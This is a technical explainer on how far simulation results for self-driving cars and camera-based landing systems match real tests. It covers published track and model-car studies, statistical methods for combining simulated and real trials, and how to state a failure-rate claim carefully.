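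In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The researchers varied how long the pedestrian waits before starting, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. A run is unsafe if the centre of the car comes within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian. The researchers simulated 1,294 random combinations, of which about 2% were unsafe, and chose seven to test on the track, where a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

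| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and unlike the unsafe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The recurrence share was therefore 5 of 8, or 62.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 91%. The hidden-failure share was 1 of 15, or 6.7%, with an interval from about 0.2% to 32%. If the simulated results had been unrelated to the real ones and the runs independent, a split at least this strong would have had less than a 1% chance of occurring, so the simulation probably had some predictive value. However, the runs included repeats of the same seven cases, so they were not fully independent and the intervals are somewhat too narrow.

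Neither share applies to all 1,294 cases. For two-thirds of the runs that tested simulated passes, the researchers chose cases for their similarity to failures, so 6.7% is probably too high for an ordinary simulated pass. The researchers also left out a group of simulated failures with long starting delays, which the track equipment could not easily reproduce.

The case's similarity to failing cases was a better warning of the hidden failure than its simulated margin. In simulation, the car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian, the second-largest distance of the seven cases, so the margin would not have flagged the failure. On the track, the car came within 1.94 m in one run of the same case and stayed more than 5.7 m away in the other two.

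The 2.5 m limit is also a crude measure of danger. The only run that ended in a collision had a minimum distance of 2.06 m, while a different run reached 1.58 m without a collision, presumably because the pedestrian was beside the car instead of in front of it. Counting only collisions would lower the recurrence share to 1 in 8.

About eight people spent half a day preparing the track, and about 25 runs took another half-day. At 25 runs a day, showing with 95% confidence that $h$ is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 runs without a failure, or 120 days, for one intersection and one pedestrian.

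### Why the car and the simulator disagreed

Some of the disagreement came from staging the test. The platform could not start automatically after a set delay, so a person watched a countdown and triggered it by hand. GPS errors could shift the car's starting position. Results also differed because the simulated lidar produced fewer points than the real one, and because Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation, which affected its timing.

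Fremont and colleagues tried to remove the staging errors by measuring what happened in four track runs and simulating each run five more times. They compared the car's paths using a measure that equals 1 when two paths are 1 m apart throughout. The real paths differed from the simulated ones by 0.9 to 1.4, while the repeated simulations differed from one another by 0.2 to 0.4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. In at least one case, Apollo failed to drive from the measured starting position, so the researchers moved the simulated car slightly.

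The recordings also show which part of the software caused each unsafe run. Perception caused one of the six, the collision, in which Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The other four were planning failures, in which Apollo alternated between yielding and driving on. The study's two shares therefore describe the whole driving system and are weak evidence about its perception alone.

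### One small car tested four ways

A 2025 experiment separated perception from the rest. Earlier work, such as *Mind the Gap!* (2021), had measured a gap between virtual and physical driving tests. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for its causes by testing a model car in four ways:

| Test method | Car's movement | Sensor data |
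|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual obstacles drawn in |
| Physical test | Real | Real |

The car was a Donkey Car, a common research platform, with a camera and a depth sensor that the researchers used as a short-range lidar. It drove on indoor tracks a few metres across while an external camera system recorded its exact position. One driving system was a neural network, trained on nearly 180,000 real images, that turned camera images directly into steering and speed commands. The other was a modular system that found obstacles in the lidar data, planned a path around them and followed it.

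The easy course had obstacles on straight sections. The hard course had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a different room, with a background the camera network had not been trained on. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

| System and course | Physical test | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
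| Lidar system, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

In total, the car failed in 7 of 29 physical runs and 5 of 29 simulated ones. The totals are close, but none of the five simulated failures recurred in the physical runs, so $r$ is zero. The car also failed physically in 7 of the 24 runs it had passed in simulation, so $h$ is 29%.

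The camera network performed worse on the hard course in simulation than in the physical tests, probably because the simulated images looked unlike the real ones it was trained on. The lidar system performed better in simulation because the simulated lidar data were too clean. The researchers confirmed the second explanation by giving the lidar system's planner the true positions of the obstacles. The physical car then completed all eight runs of the hard course, as the simulated one did, and the difference between their paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. Perception had caused all four of the earlier physical failures, none of which occurred in simulation.

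The table below shows how much each method differed from the physical test. The path difference is the Fréchet distance, which is roughly the largest gap between two paths when both are followed in order.

| Difference from the physical test | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement: path through sharp turns, without perception | 0.38 m | 0.01 m | Not tested |
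| Perception: average lidar error | About 0.1 m | About 0.1 m | Under 0.04 m |
| Behaviour: path of the camera network, hard course | 3.25 m | 3.55 m | 0.30 m |
| Behaviour: path of the lidar system, hard course | 1.37 m | 1.49 m | 0.84 m |

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the method also used in *Dream to Fly*, almost eliminated the movement gap, which is unsurprising, since a real car did the moving. It did nothing for perception, and the car's behaviour on the hard course was no closer to reality than in pure simulation. Mixed reality narrowed the perception gap as well, and its failure counts matched the physical ones on every course. (Measures of image similarity improved too.)

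Mixed-reality tests of a landing system can put a virtual aircraft on a real runway, but they still need real fog, darkness or low sun. The virtual objects also have to appear in the right place. When the researchers placed two obstacles side by side, the overlap between the real and virtual ones in the image fell from 0.75 at 40 cm to 0.29 at 160 cm. A landing camera works at much longer distances, and a 1° error in its recorded direction would shift a virtual aircraft by 35 m at a distance of 2 km.

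### When engineers trust simulated perception

People who test driving systems professionally make a similar distinction between perception and the rest of the software. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. They judged a simulator by the purpose of the test, so one that is good enough for planning or control may be unsuitable for perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. Two said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are expensive or difficult to reproduce.

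Teams use simulation for large numbers of scenarios and for dangerous ones, then add real hardware, test tracks and public roads. The order is not always fixed, and teams return to simulation when the software changes. Several interviewees hoped that newer methods such as Gaussian splatting would narrow the gap between simulation and reality, but noted that reflections and materials remain difficult.

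One interviewee pointed out that a neural network can behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the vehicle's computer. If a paired test runs the original network in simulation and the compressed one on the road, the results could differ because of the software as well as the sensor data, and better graphics would not fix the software difference.

None of the interviewees described an established method for deciding when simulated scenarios are realistic enough. Nine people are too few to represent an industry, and the researchers found seven of them through existing contacts. The researchers also relied on the interviewees' accounts and did not inspect the companies' tests, so the interviews are better evidence of how engineers reason about simulators than of how accurate the simulators are.

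### A partly hidden stop sign

Simulation and reality can agree about what makes perception worse without agreeing about how often it fails. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, shows how much less evidence the weaker kind of agreement needs. They tested how early five image-recognition networks could detect a stop sign. The car has to recognise the sign before it reaches its stopping distance

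$$d=\frac{s\,t}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250f}$$

where $d$ is in metres, $s$ is the speed in km/h, $t$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction of the road. At 30 mph on dry asphalt, with a one-second reaction time, this is about 26 m. A test counted as safe if the average confidence of the five networks reached 0.75 before that point and stayed there.

The first set of simulations, run in the driving simulator CARLA, covered 972 scenarios that combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and altered signs. Of the weather conditions, fog and low light lowered performance the most. Obstruction could also keep confidence low in clear weather. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, average confidence was near zero at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 only 13.55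 m from the sign.

The paper reports two real drives, both with a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 25 mph, the networks had not detected the sign when the car reached its stopping distance of about 19 m, and their confidence did not pass 0.75 until the car was about 13 m away. At 10 mph, they detected the sign early, but their confidence dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 m away, then recovered just before the car reached its stopping distance of 6 m. The simulations had also produced both late detection and sudden losses of confidence.

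This is agreement in direction at most. The paper reports no real drive with the sign in full view, so it is unclear how much difference the person made. It also reports none in fog or low sun, so the main finding about weather was not tested in the real world. The drives are even weaker evidence about failure rates. Both broke the safety rule, but two failures in two tests are compatible with any true failure rate above about 22%. Vassilev and colleagues describe the validation as qualitative and point out that CARLA simplifies weather and leaves out the motion blur of a real camera at speed.

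### Does simulation at least get the order right?

Developers sometimes argue that a simulator shows which conditions are harder and which system is better, even if its absolute rates are wrong. The Apollo study supports this for broad groups of cases. On the track, 62.5% of runs were unsafe for cases that failed in simulation, 10% for cases similar to failures, and none for the rest. In the TNO study of matched scenes, simulation also ranked two related detectors correctly every time.

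Public-road data also give some support. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events such as intersections and stops from road tests, replayed the first two seconds of each and let the simulator continue for eight more. Measures such as how well the car kept to the centre of its lane were highly correlated between the road and the simulation. But each simulation began from a real situation and ran only briefly, and agreement on lane-keeping does not show that the same events would end in failure in both.

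In other comparisons, simulation ranked some systems incorrectly. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) describes an experiment by Kadian and colleagues, who tested nine navigation programs on an indoor robot and in a simulation made from a scan of its laboratory. The correlation between real and simulated success rates was only 0.18, and simulation put 9 of the 36 possible pairs of programs in the wrong order. After the researchers tuned the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. That is encouraging, but if they tuned it using the real results of the same nine programs, a program not used in the tuning would be a better test.

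Correlation does not show how costly a wrong order is. *SimFoundry* (2026), a system for generating robot test scenes, therefore also reports the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,|x_i-x_j|\;\mathbf 1\big[(y_i<y_j)\neq(x_i<x_j)\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the real score of system $i$, $y_i$ is its simulated score, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if simulation puts a pair in the wrong order. For each system, the formula takes the largest difference in real scores among its misordered pairs, then averages these differences over all $N$ systems. Swapping two systems with nearly equal real scores adds little to the average.

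In the model-car experiment, simulation reversed the ranking of the two systems on the hard course. The camera network succeeded in all its physical runs and the lidar system in half, but their simulated success rates were 0% and 100%. The MMRV is 0.5, so a developer who relied on the simulator would have chosen a system that succeeds half as often. Simulation also got the order of conditions wrong. In simulation, only the hard course was difficult for the camera network, but in reality the network failed only in the new room. The TNO simulation also misordered conditions, rating a dry night as harder than a rainy one.

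These results suggest that a simulated ranking is more trustworthy when the systems being ranked are similar. The simulator's errors probably affected the two TNO detectors similarly. The camera network and the lidar system depended on different simulated sensors, one of which made detection too hard and the other too easy. Ranking conditions raises the same problem, since a simulator may render darkness badly and rain well.

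Even a correct ranking of models may hold only for the conditions tested. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) ran seven driving models in CARLA on familiar situations and on matching ones with an unfamiliar element, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. PlanT 2.0 scored higher than TransFuser++ in the familiar situations (86.4 to 80.8 out of 100) but lower in the unfamiliar ones (64.8 to 67.5). They do not argue that these results transfer directly to real roads. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used real recordings, found that the ranking of six driving models on two established benchmarks did not carry over to scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path at a new site.

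### The gap between a test track and a road

A physical test only approximates real use. At GoMentum, the dummy moved in a straight line at 1 m/s and did not react to the car. The roads had fresh paving and clear markings, and the speed limit was below 30 mph. A simulator could match every run there and still give wrong results for a child running out from behind a van on a worn, wet street.

A difference in speed alone can change how well simulated and real tests agree. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared simulated stunts at up to 12.8 m/s with drives by a real vehicle at up to 5.6 m/s. Measurements of the path's shape agreed directly, but others, such as how fast the car rotated, agreed only after the researchers adjusted for the difference in speed. Perception tests have no equally simple correction, because a faster car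 has less time to detect an object and its images have more motion blur.

Model cars are further still from ordinary traffic. The Donkey Car's depth sensor reached only 5 m, and the car drove indoors at walking pace or slower. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that the car's small size, the simple tracks and the simulator's imperfect graphics may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators, though not necessarily to the same degree. In their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues also say that physical tests on scaled cars are not enough to show that results transfer to full-size vehicles. The 29% hidden-failure share is good evidence that a simulator can miss many perception failures, but it is not a reliable estimate for road cars, let alone aircraft.

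## Correcting a simulated failure rate with real tests

Every real test repeats a scenario that either fails or passes in simulation. Combining the simulated failure rate $s$ with the recurrence share $r$ and the hidden-failure share $h$ therefore gives the real failure rate:

$$P=s\,r+(1-s)\,h$$

This holds even for an inaccurate simulator, as long as $r$ and $h$ reflect the mix of scenarios found in real use. The values measured on roads so far, such as the hidden-failure share of 29% for the model car, come from deliberately hard tests, so they cannot be used in the formula for ordinary driving.

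Take a landing system that fails on 1 in 10,000 simulated approaches. Suppose that 60% of those failures recur and that 0.1% of the simulated passes fail in reality. Then

$$P=0.0001\times0.6+0.9999\times0.001\approx0.00006+0.00100=0.00106$$

The real failure rate is more than ten times the simulated rate, and the simulation missed 94% of the real failures. False alarms have little effect here, because the real rate would rise only to 0.0011 if every simulated failure recurred in the real world.

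The developer therefore needs a good estimate of $h$. By the rule of three, showing that $h$ is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 real approaches without a failure, all of them approaches that pass in simulation. Using the simulator this way saves almost no real flights, because 9,999 out of 10,000 approaches pass in simulation, and a developer without a simulator could fly nearly the same 30,000 approaches and bound the real failure rate directly.

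### Adjusting for an easy or hard sample

Simulation can reduce the number of real tests needed by showing whether a small sample was easier or harder than usual. Suppose a developer flies 200 real approaches and 6 fail (3%). In simulation, 8 of the same 200 fail (4%), but the failure rate over 100,000 further simulated approaches from the same mix of conditions is only 3%. The 200 approaches were probably a little harder than average, so the 3% measured in real flight is probably a little too high.

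The method of control variates makes this adjustment, and *Sim2Val* applies it to vehicle testing. Let $\bar F$ be the average real result over $n$ paired tests, $\bar G$ the average simulated result over the same tests, and $\bar G'$ the average over $k$ additional simulated tests. The estimate is

$$\hat P=\bar F+\beta\,(\bar G'-\bar G)$$

With $\beta=0.5$, the example gives 3% + 0.5 × (3% − 4%) = 2.5%. The simulator affects the estimate only through the difference between two simulated averages, so a constant error in the simulated rates cancels out. For any fixed $\beta$, the estimate is right on average even if the system fails twice as often in simulation as in reality.

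The choice of $\beta$ affects the estimate's variance, which is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat P)=\frac1n\Big(\mathrm{Var}(F)-2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)\Big)+\frac{\beta^2}{k}\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives the best value, and substituting it back gives the smallest variance:

$$\beta^*=\frac{k}{n+k}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat P)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{n+k}\,\rho^2\right)$$

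Here $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. An estimate from real tests alone would have a variance of $\mathrm{Var}(F)/n$. When there are many more simulated tests than real ones ($k \gg n$), that variance is multiplied by about $1-\rho^2$. At a correlation of 0.9 this factor is 0.19, so about a fifth as many real tests give the same precision.

### Why rare failures gain less

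Correlations of 0.9 are hard to reach when each result is just a pass or a fail. Suppose the system fails on 1% of approaches in reality and 1% in simulation, and half of the failures are shared. Both then fail on 0.5% of approaches, and

$$\rho=\frac{0.005-0.01\times0.01}{0.01\times0.99}\approx0.49$$

The variance falls by a fraction $\rho^2$, or about a quarter, so measuring a 1% failure rate to within 10% of its value would take about 7,500 real approaches instead of 10,000.

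For rare failures, $\rho^2$ is approximately the recurrence share multiplied by the recall. A correlation of 0.9 would result, for example, if 90% of simulated failures recurred in real tests and simulation predicted 90% of real failures. In the opening example, simulation predicted only 0.00006 of the real failure rate of 0.00106, a recall of 5.7%. With a recurrence share of 0.6, $\rho^2$ is 0.6 × 0.057, or about 0.03, so even unlimited simulation would reduce the number of real tests needed by only about 3%.

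### What *Sim2Val* found

*Sim2Val*, a paper by researchers mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, tried the method on cars and on a four-legged robot. One comparison used open-loop simulation as the simulated test and closed-loop simulation in place of the real one.

| Quantity measured | Cheap and expensive test | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest vehicle, at intersections | Simulated and real driving | 0.995 | Variance 82.9% lower |
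| Path error, near long vehicles | Open-loop and closed-loop simulation | 0.79 | 350 paired tests as good as 715 expensive ones |
| Speed error of the robot | Simulated and real walking | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |

In the first row, 138 paired events and 781 extra simulations were as informative as 807 real events. The number of extra simulations limited the benefit, since an unlimited number would have cut the variance by 99% at that correlation.

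These quantities are averages of continuous measurements from every run. The study's closest measure to a failure rate is the share of runs in which a collision was less than a second away. At intersections, its correlation between open-loop and closed-loop simulation was only about 0.43. With the 565 pairs and 1,320 extra runs used there, the formula gives a saving of about 13%.

Training a program to predict the real result from the simulated one and a description of the scenario can sometimes raise a low correlation. For the walking robot, this raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. But the training used up 40 or 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6%. The paper equates this with 38% more real tests, which seems too high. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a 6% reduction equals the effect of about 6% more tests.

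### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians developed a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, for problems such as classifying galaxies, where people label a few images and a neural network labels the rest. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robot tests. Its simplest form takes the average simulated result and adds the average error found in the paired tests:

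$$\hat P=\bar G'+(\bar F-\bar G)$$

This is the control-variate estimate with $\beta$ fixed at 1, which can increase the variance when the simulator is poor. If the real and simulated results have equal variance and simulation is abundant, the variance is multiplied by $2(1-\rho)$, so it falls only if the correlation $\rho$ exceeds 0.5. In the example with 1% failure rates and half the failures shared, the correlation is just under 0.5, so this version would not reduce the variance, while the best $\beta$ would reduce it by about a quarter.

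Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1. With 60 paired tests and 700 extra simulations, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, and the width of the confidence interval for the average score shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. The researchers calculated that the method saved over 25% of the hardware trials needed to get an equally narrow interval from real tests alone. For a second control program, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the second program's correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped.

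Their intervals hold for any number of tests if the tests are a random sample of real use and the scores have known limits. Badithela and colleagues point out that *Sim2Val*'s intervals lack this guarantee because their variance is estimated from the same few pairs. In their experiments, those intervals contained the true value less often as the number of simulations grew. The problem is worse when failures are rare, because if none of the paired tests fails in reality, the estimated variance and covariance are both zero and the method gives a failure rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

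Pairs of real and simulated tests may also be unavailable, for instance because the real flights tested an earlier version of the software. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) replace the matching simulation with a neural network that predicts the result of each test. They trained it on results from other places or software versions, then corrected its average error with tests of the current system. American driving data reduced the variance of an estimate for Germany by 15 to 20%. Results from five earlier versions of a driving program reduced the variance for the sixth by 38.4%, although that experiment used closed-loop simulation instead of real driving. The tests used for the correction still have to come from the intended conditions of use. The method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues leave rare, extreme outcomes to future work.

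### Intervals that hold for any simulator

A developer may want a bound that remains valid even if the simulator is badly wrong. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, achieve this by using simulations only to choose bets. (Their earlier work, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), used bets to produce a single estimate without an interval.)

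For each possible failure rate $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against $m$ being the true rate. After real test $t$, the wealth becomes

$$M_t(m)=M_{t-1}(m)\,\big[1+\lambda_t(m)\,(y_t-m)\big]$$

where $y_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and $\lambda_t$ is the stake, fixed before the result is known. If $m$ is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The 95% interval therefore excludes every $m$ for which it does. The stakes come from a collection of simulators, and those that fit the real results so far get more influence. Bad simulators lead to bad bets and a wide interval, but the interval remains valid.

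Across synthetic data and tests of three kinds of robot, the intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those from the methods Chen and Weng used for comparison. They were 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real tests, and 10% narrower with 10 or fewer.

The method cannot shorten a long series of clean tests, though. The stake has to stay above $-1/(1-m)$, since a larger bet could leave the gambler in debt. Each pass therefore multiplies the wealth by less than $1/(1-m)$, and after $n$ passes

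$$M_n(m)<\frac{1}{(1-m)^n}$$

The wealth can reach 20 only if $(1-m)^n$ is below 0.05, which is the condition behind the rule of three. Even with perfect bets, the developer needs about 30,000 real approaches without a failure to bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000. Getting that bound from fewer approaches requires an assumption about the simulator.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use similar bets to decide whether an updated controller is safe to deploy. They reweight real recordings of the old controller by how likely the new one would have been to take the same actions. The simulator's quality affects how many recordings they need, but not the guarantee. The old controller must be safe, choose its actions at random with known probabilities, and sometimes take the actions the new one favors. A landing system that always gives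 the same command for the same image does not meet the requirement for random actions.

### Assuming a limit on the gap

The opposite approach assumes that the simulator is accurate to within some limit. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) derive an upper bound on the failure rate from simulated runs alone. The basic version assumes that the simulator matches reality exactly, which they acknowledge is never quite true. They also give versions that allow for a specified gap between simulation and reality.

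A million simulated approaches without a failure put the simulated failure rate below 3 in a million. If the real rate is at most 1,000 in a million higher, it is below 1,003 in a million. Nearly all of that bound comes from the assumed gap between the simulated and real rates, which the simulations did not test.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, let the gap vary with the state $x$ of the vehicle and the command $u$ it receives. They compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator at many states, and fit a function $g$ that is at least as large as the measured differences. To cover the states in between, they add two allowances:

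$$\gamma(x,u)=g(x,u)+L\,\epsilon+\delta$$

Every possible state lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of a tested state, $L$ limits how fast the quantities can change between states, and $\delta$ covers the error from averaging a finite number of random runs. The bound $\gamma$ applies to the average next state and holds with a stated probability. It requires a known limit on the simulator's random variation. Ignoring that variation can be dangerous. An earlier controller, designed as if the simulator were deterministic, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from the same starting point.

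In this study the detailed simulator stands in for reality, so $\gamma$ does not measure the gap between that simulator and a real vehicle. To bound that gap in the same way, a developer would need real measurements throughout the operating domain. Ten values for each of the six ranges that describe a landing approach make a million combinations, before any change in weather. The limit $L$ is also a problem for neural networks because their output can change abruptly, as when slight changes to the pixels steered the simulated taxiing aircraft off course.

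### Looking for the failures that simulation missed

If real tests are scarce, it makes sense to spend some of them where simulation is most likely to be wrong. A Gaussian process can help to find those places. It is a statistical model that predicts the result of an untested scenario from the results of similar ones, and becomes less certain as the nearest test gets farther away. One common choice makes the correlation between scenarios $z$ and $z'$

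$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\ell$ sets how far the influence of each test extends.

In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on simulated failures and a few real tests. They placed the real tests in regions where the simulation, and later the model itself, predicted success, so any failure there was one the prediction had missed. In one task, a robot arm pushed a T-shaped block to a target. The simulator left out the limits of the arm's reach, and predictions from simulation alone caught 11% of the real failures in a set of 20 test runs. After 20 real training runs, the model caught 89%, although its accuracy on successful runs fell from 91% to 82%. For a small racing car whose simulator left out sideways slip, 30 real runs raised the share of failures caught from 36% to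 100%.

Both tasks suited the method because each scenario had only two variables and the missing physics caused failures over a large, connected region, which a few tests could locate. If a camera system mistook one particular river for a runway, the failure region would be much smaller, and testers would learn little about it from a success at the next airport. The method also assumes that some simulated failures occur in reality.

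*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for scenarios with hundreds of variables. The method selects scenarios unlike those already tested, predicts which of them will fail, and tests a varied batch of the likely failures. It then updates the prediction and repeats. The prediction applies the control-variate formula to groups of similar scenarios, so it can weight simulation more heavily where simulated and predicted real results agree.

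One perception experiment paired real KITTI street scenes with computer-generated copies. Including the simulated results raised the share of selected scenes that were failures from 14% to 24%, and the share of failures that the predictor recognised from 18% to 49%. On a motion-planning dataset, the simulated results helped less because their correlation with the predicted results was only about 0.15 in the regions with failures. *Sim2Val* had found correlations of around 0.8 for some average measures on the same dataset. A strong overall correlation can therefore come mostly from ordinary runs and be weak among failures.

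The 24% is the search's success rate and doesn't measure how often perception fails in ordinary driving. Weighting the results afterwards would not fix this, because the method gives many scenes no chance of selection. A developer who wants to find failures and also estimate their rate should reserve some real tests for a random sample.

### Where to spend the real tests

In the four-condition landing example, night fog contributed 0.000100 of the 0.000178 simulated failures per approach. If the real failure rate in night fog is five times the simulated rate, its contribution rises to 0.000500 and the total to 0.000578, or 1 failure in 1,730 approaches. Night fog then accounts for 87% of all failures.

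To decide where to test, the developer can set a worst plausible real failure rate for each condition. The values below are invented, but they would normally reflect how well the simulator matched real data in that condition. The last column gives the number of failure-free real approaches that would rule out the worst rate with 95% confidence.

| Condition | Exposure | Simulated rate | Worst plausible rate | Possible increase in total | Clean approaches needed |
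|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.000008 | 150,000 |
| Clear night | 15% | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.000060 | 5,000 |
| Daytime fog | 4% | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.000080 | 1,000 |
| Night fog | 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.000400 | 59 |

Night fog could change the total the most, and it needs by far the fewest tests. But if the developer flew approaches at random, it would take about 5,900 to get 59 in night fog, so the crew has to wait for night fog or go where it is common. Ruling out a 5% failure rate also still allows a real rate well above the simulated 1%. Showing that the real rate is below 1% takes about 300 approaches without a failure.

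If the aim is to estimate the total as precisely as possible, a standard rule called Neyman allocation gives each condition a number of tests proportional to

$$w_c\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)}$$

where $w_c$ is the exposure and $p_c$ the failure rate. With the simulated rates, this assigns 37% of the real tests to clear days, 31% to clear nights, 18% to daytime fog and 14% to night fog. The rule depends on the same simulated rates that the tests are supposed to check, so the developer should recalculate the shares as real results arrive.

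Clear days need testing even though their worst plausible failure rate adds little to the total. Setting that rate at only twice the simulated one assumes that the simulator is already known to be accurate in clear weather. If the real clear-day rate were 0.001, it would add about 0.0008 to the total, twice as much as the error in night fog. Ruling this out takes 3,000 approaches without a failure. Some of these could come from ordinary flights on which the camera system runs without controlling the aircraft, but such open-loop tests would miss failures that develop only when the system steers the aircraft.

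Suppose the developer flies 60 approaches in night fog and 3 fail. The estimate for that condition becomes 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. If the other three simulated rates are right, the total is between 0.00018 and 0.0015. The correction applies only to night fog. Multiplying the daytime-fog rate by five as well would assume the simulator has the same fault there, which is doubtful if the fault is in how it renders the aircraft's landing lights.

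### When no real test fails

If all 60 approaches succeed, the real results are identical, so their correlation with the simulated results is undefined. The developer can conclude that the failure rate in night fog is probably below 5%, but cannot use control variates to lower that bound toward the simulated 1%, even with more simulation.

That leaves milder differences, such as the distance at which the camera first detects the runway. Sixty approaches may be enough to show that simulated and real distances agree closely, but inferring a failure rate from that agreement requires a physical argument that the rare failures have the same cause as the ordinary variation in distance.

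A reasonable argument of this kind exists for daytime fog. Contrast depends on the ratio of distance to visibility, so tests at 1 km visibility give some evidence about shorter distances in thicker fog. The developer can check part of the argument by predicting the detection distance at 700 m visibility before flying in those conditions. The prediction becomes less reliable as the fog gets thicker than any tested, and it covers only failures caused by low contrast. The argument does not extend to night fog, which the aircraft's own lights illuminate. Failures caused by a drop of water on the lens or a row of street lamps that resembles a runway need separate arguments and tests.

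## Stating and judging the safety claim

A regulator or an airline usually sees only the developer's statement of a failure rate, and a developer can write a careful or a careless statement from the same tests.

### One result, two wordings

The hypothetical landing system failed on 0.000178 of simulated approaches, and on 3 of 60 real approaches in night fog. Its developer could write:

> In millions of simulated approaches by day, by night and in fog, the landing system failed fewer than 2 times in 10,000.

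This may be true, but a reader cannot tell from it what counts as a failure, how much of the fog was at night, or that the failure rate in night fog was five times higher in flight than in simulation.

Suppose the developer also flew 300 clear-day approaches at five airports without a failure, and the distances at which the camera first found the runway matched the simulated ones to within 5%. A sound wording of the same result would be:

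> Landing software 4.2, running on its flight computer, gives undetected wrong guidance on an estimated 6 in 10,000 approaches. Wrong guidance means a position error above the alert limit for more than 2 seconds while the output remains marked as valid. The estimate assumes 80% clear days, 15% clear nights, 4% daytime fog and 1% night fog. The night-fog rate comes from 60 real approaches with 3 failures, and the other rates come from simulator 7.1. Real flights support the simulator's results only for clear days, based on 300 approaches at five airports. Because there were few night-fog flights, the total could be from 2 to 15 in 10,000, assuming the simulator is right in the other three conditions. The clear-day flights alone do not rule out a clear-day failure rate of 1%.

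The estimate is three times the simulated estimate because it uses a measured failure rate in place of a simulated one. The last sentence matters most because the low total depends on trusting the simulator in clear weather. A clear-day failure rate of 1% would by itself add 80 failures per 10,000 approaches.

| Part of the claim | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Failure | One reader assumes a crash, another a single bad image |
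| Unit | A rate per image looks far smaller than a rate per approach |
| Conditions and exposure | An operator at a foggy airport expects the same rate |
| Software and computer | The rate outlives the version that earned it |
| Simulator version | Nobody can repeat the result after a change to the fog model |
| Real tests | Simulated and measured rates look alike |
| Validated region | The clear-night rate looks as well supported as the clear-day one |
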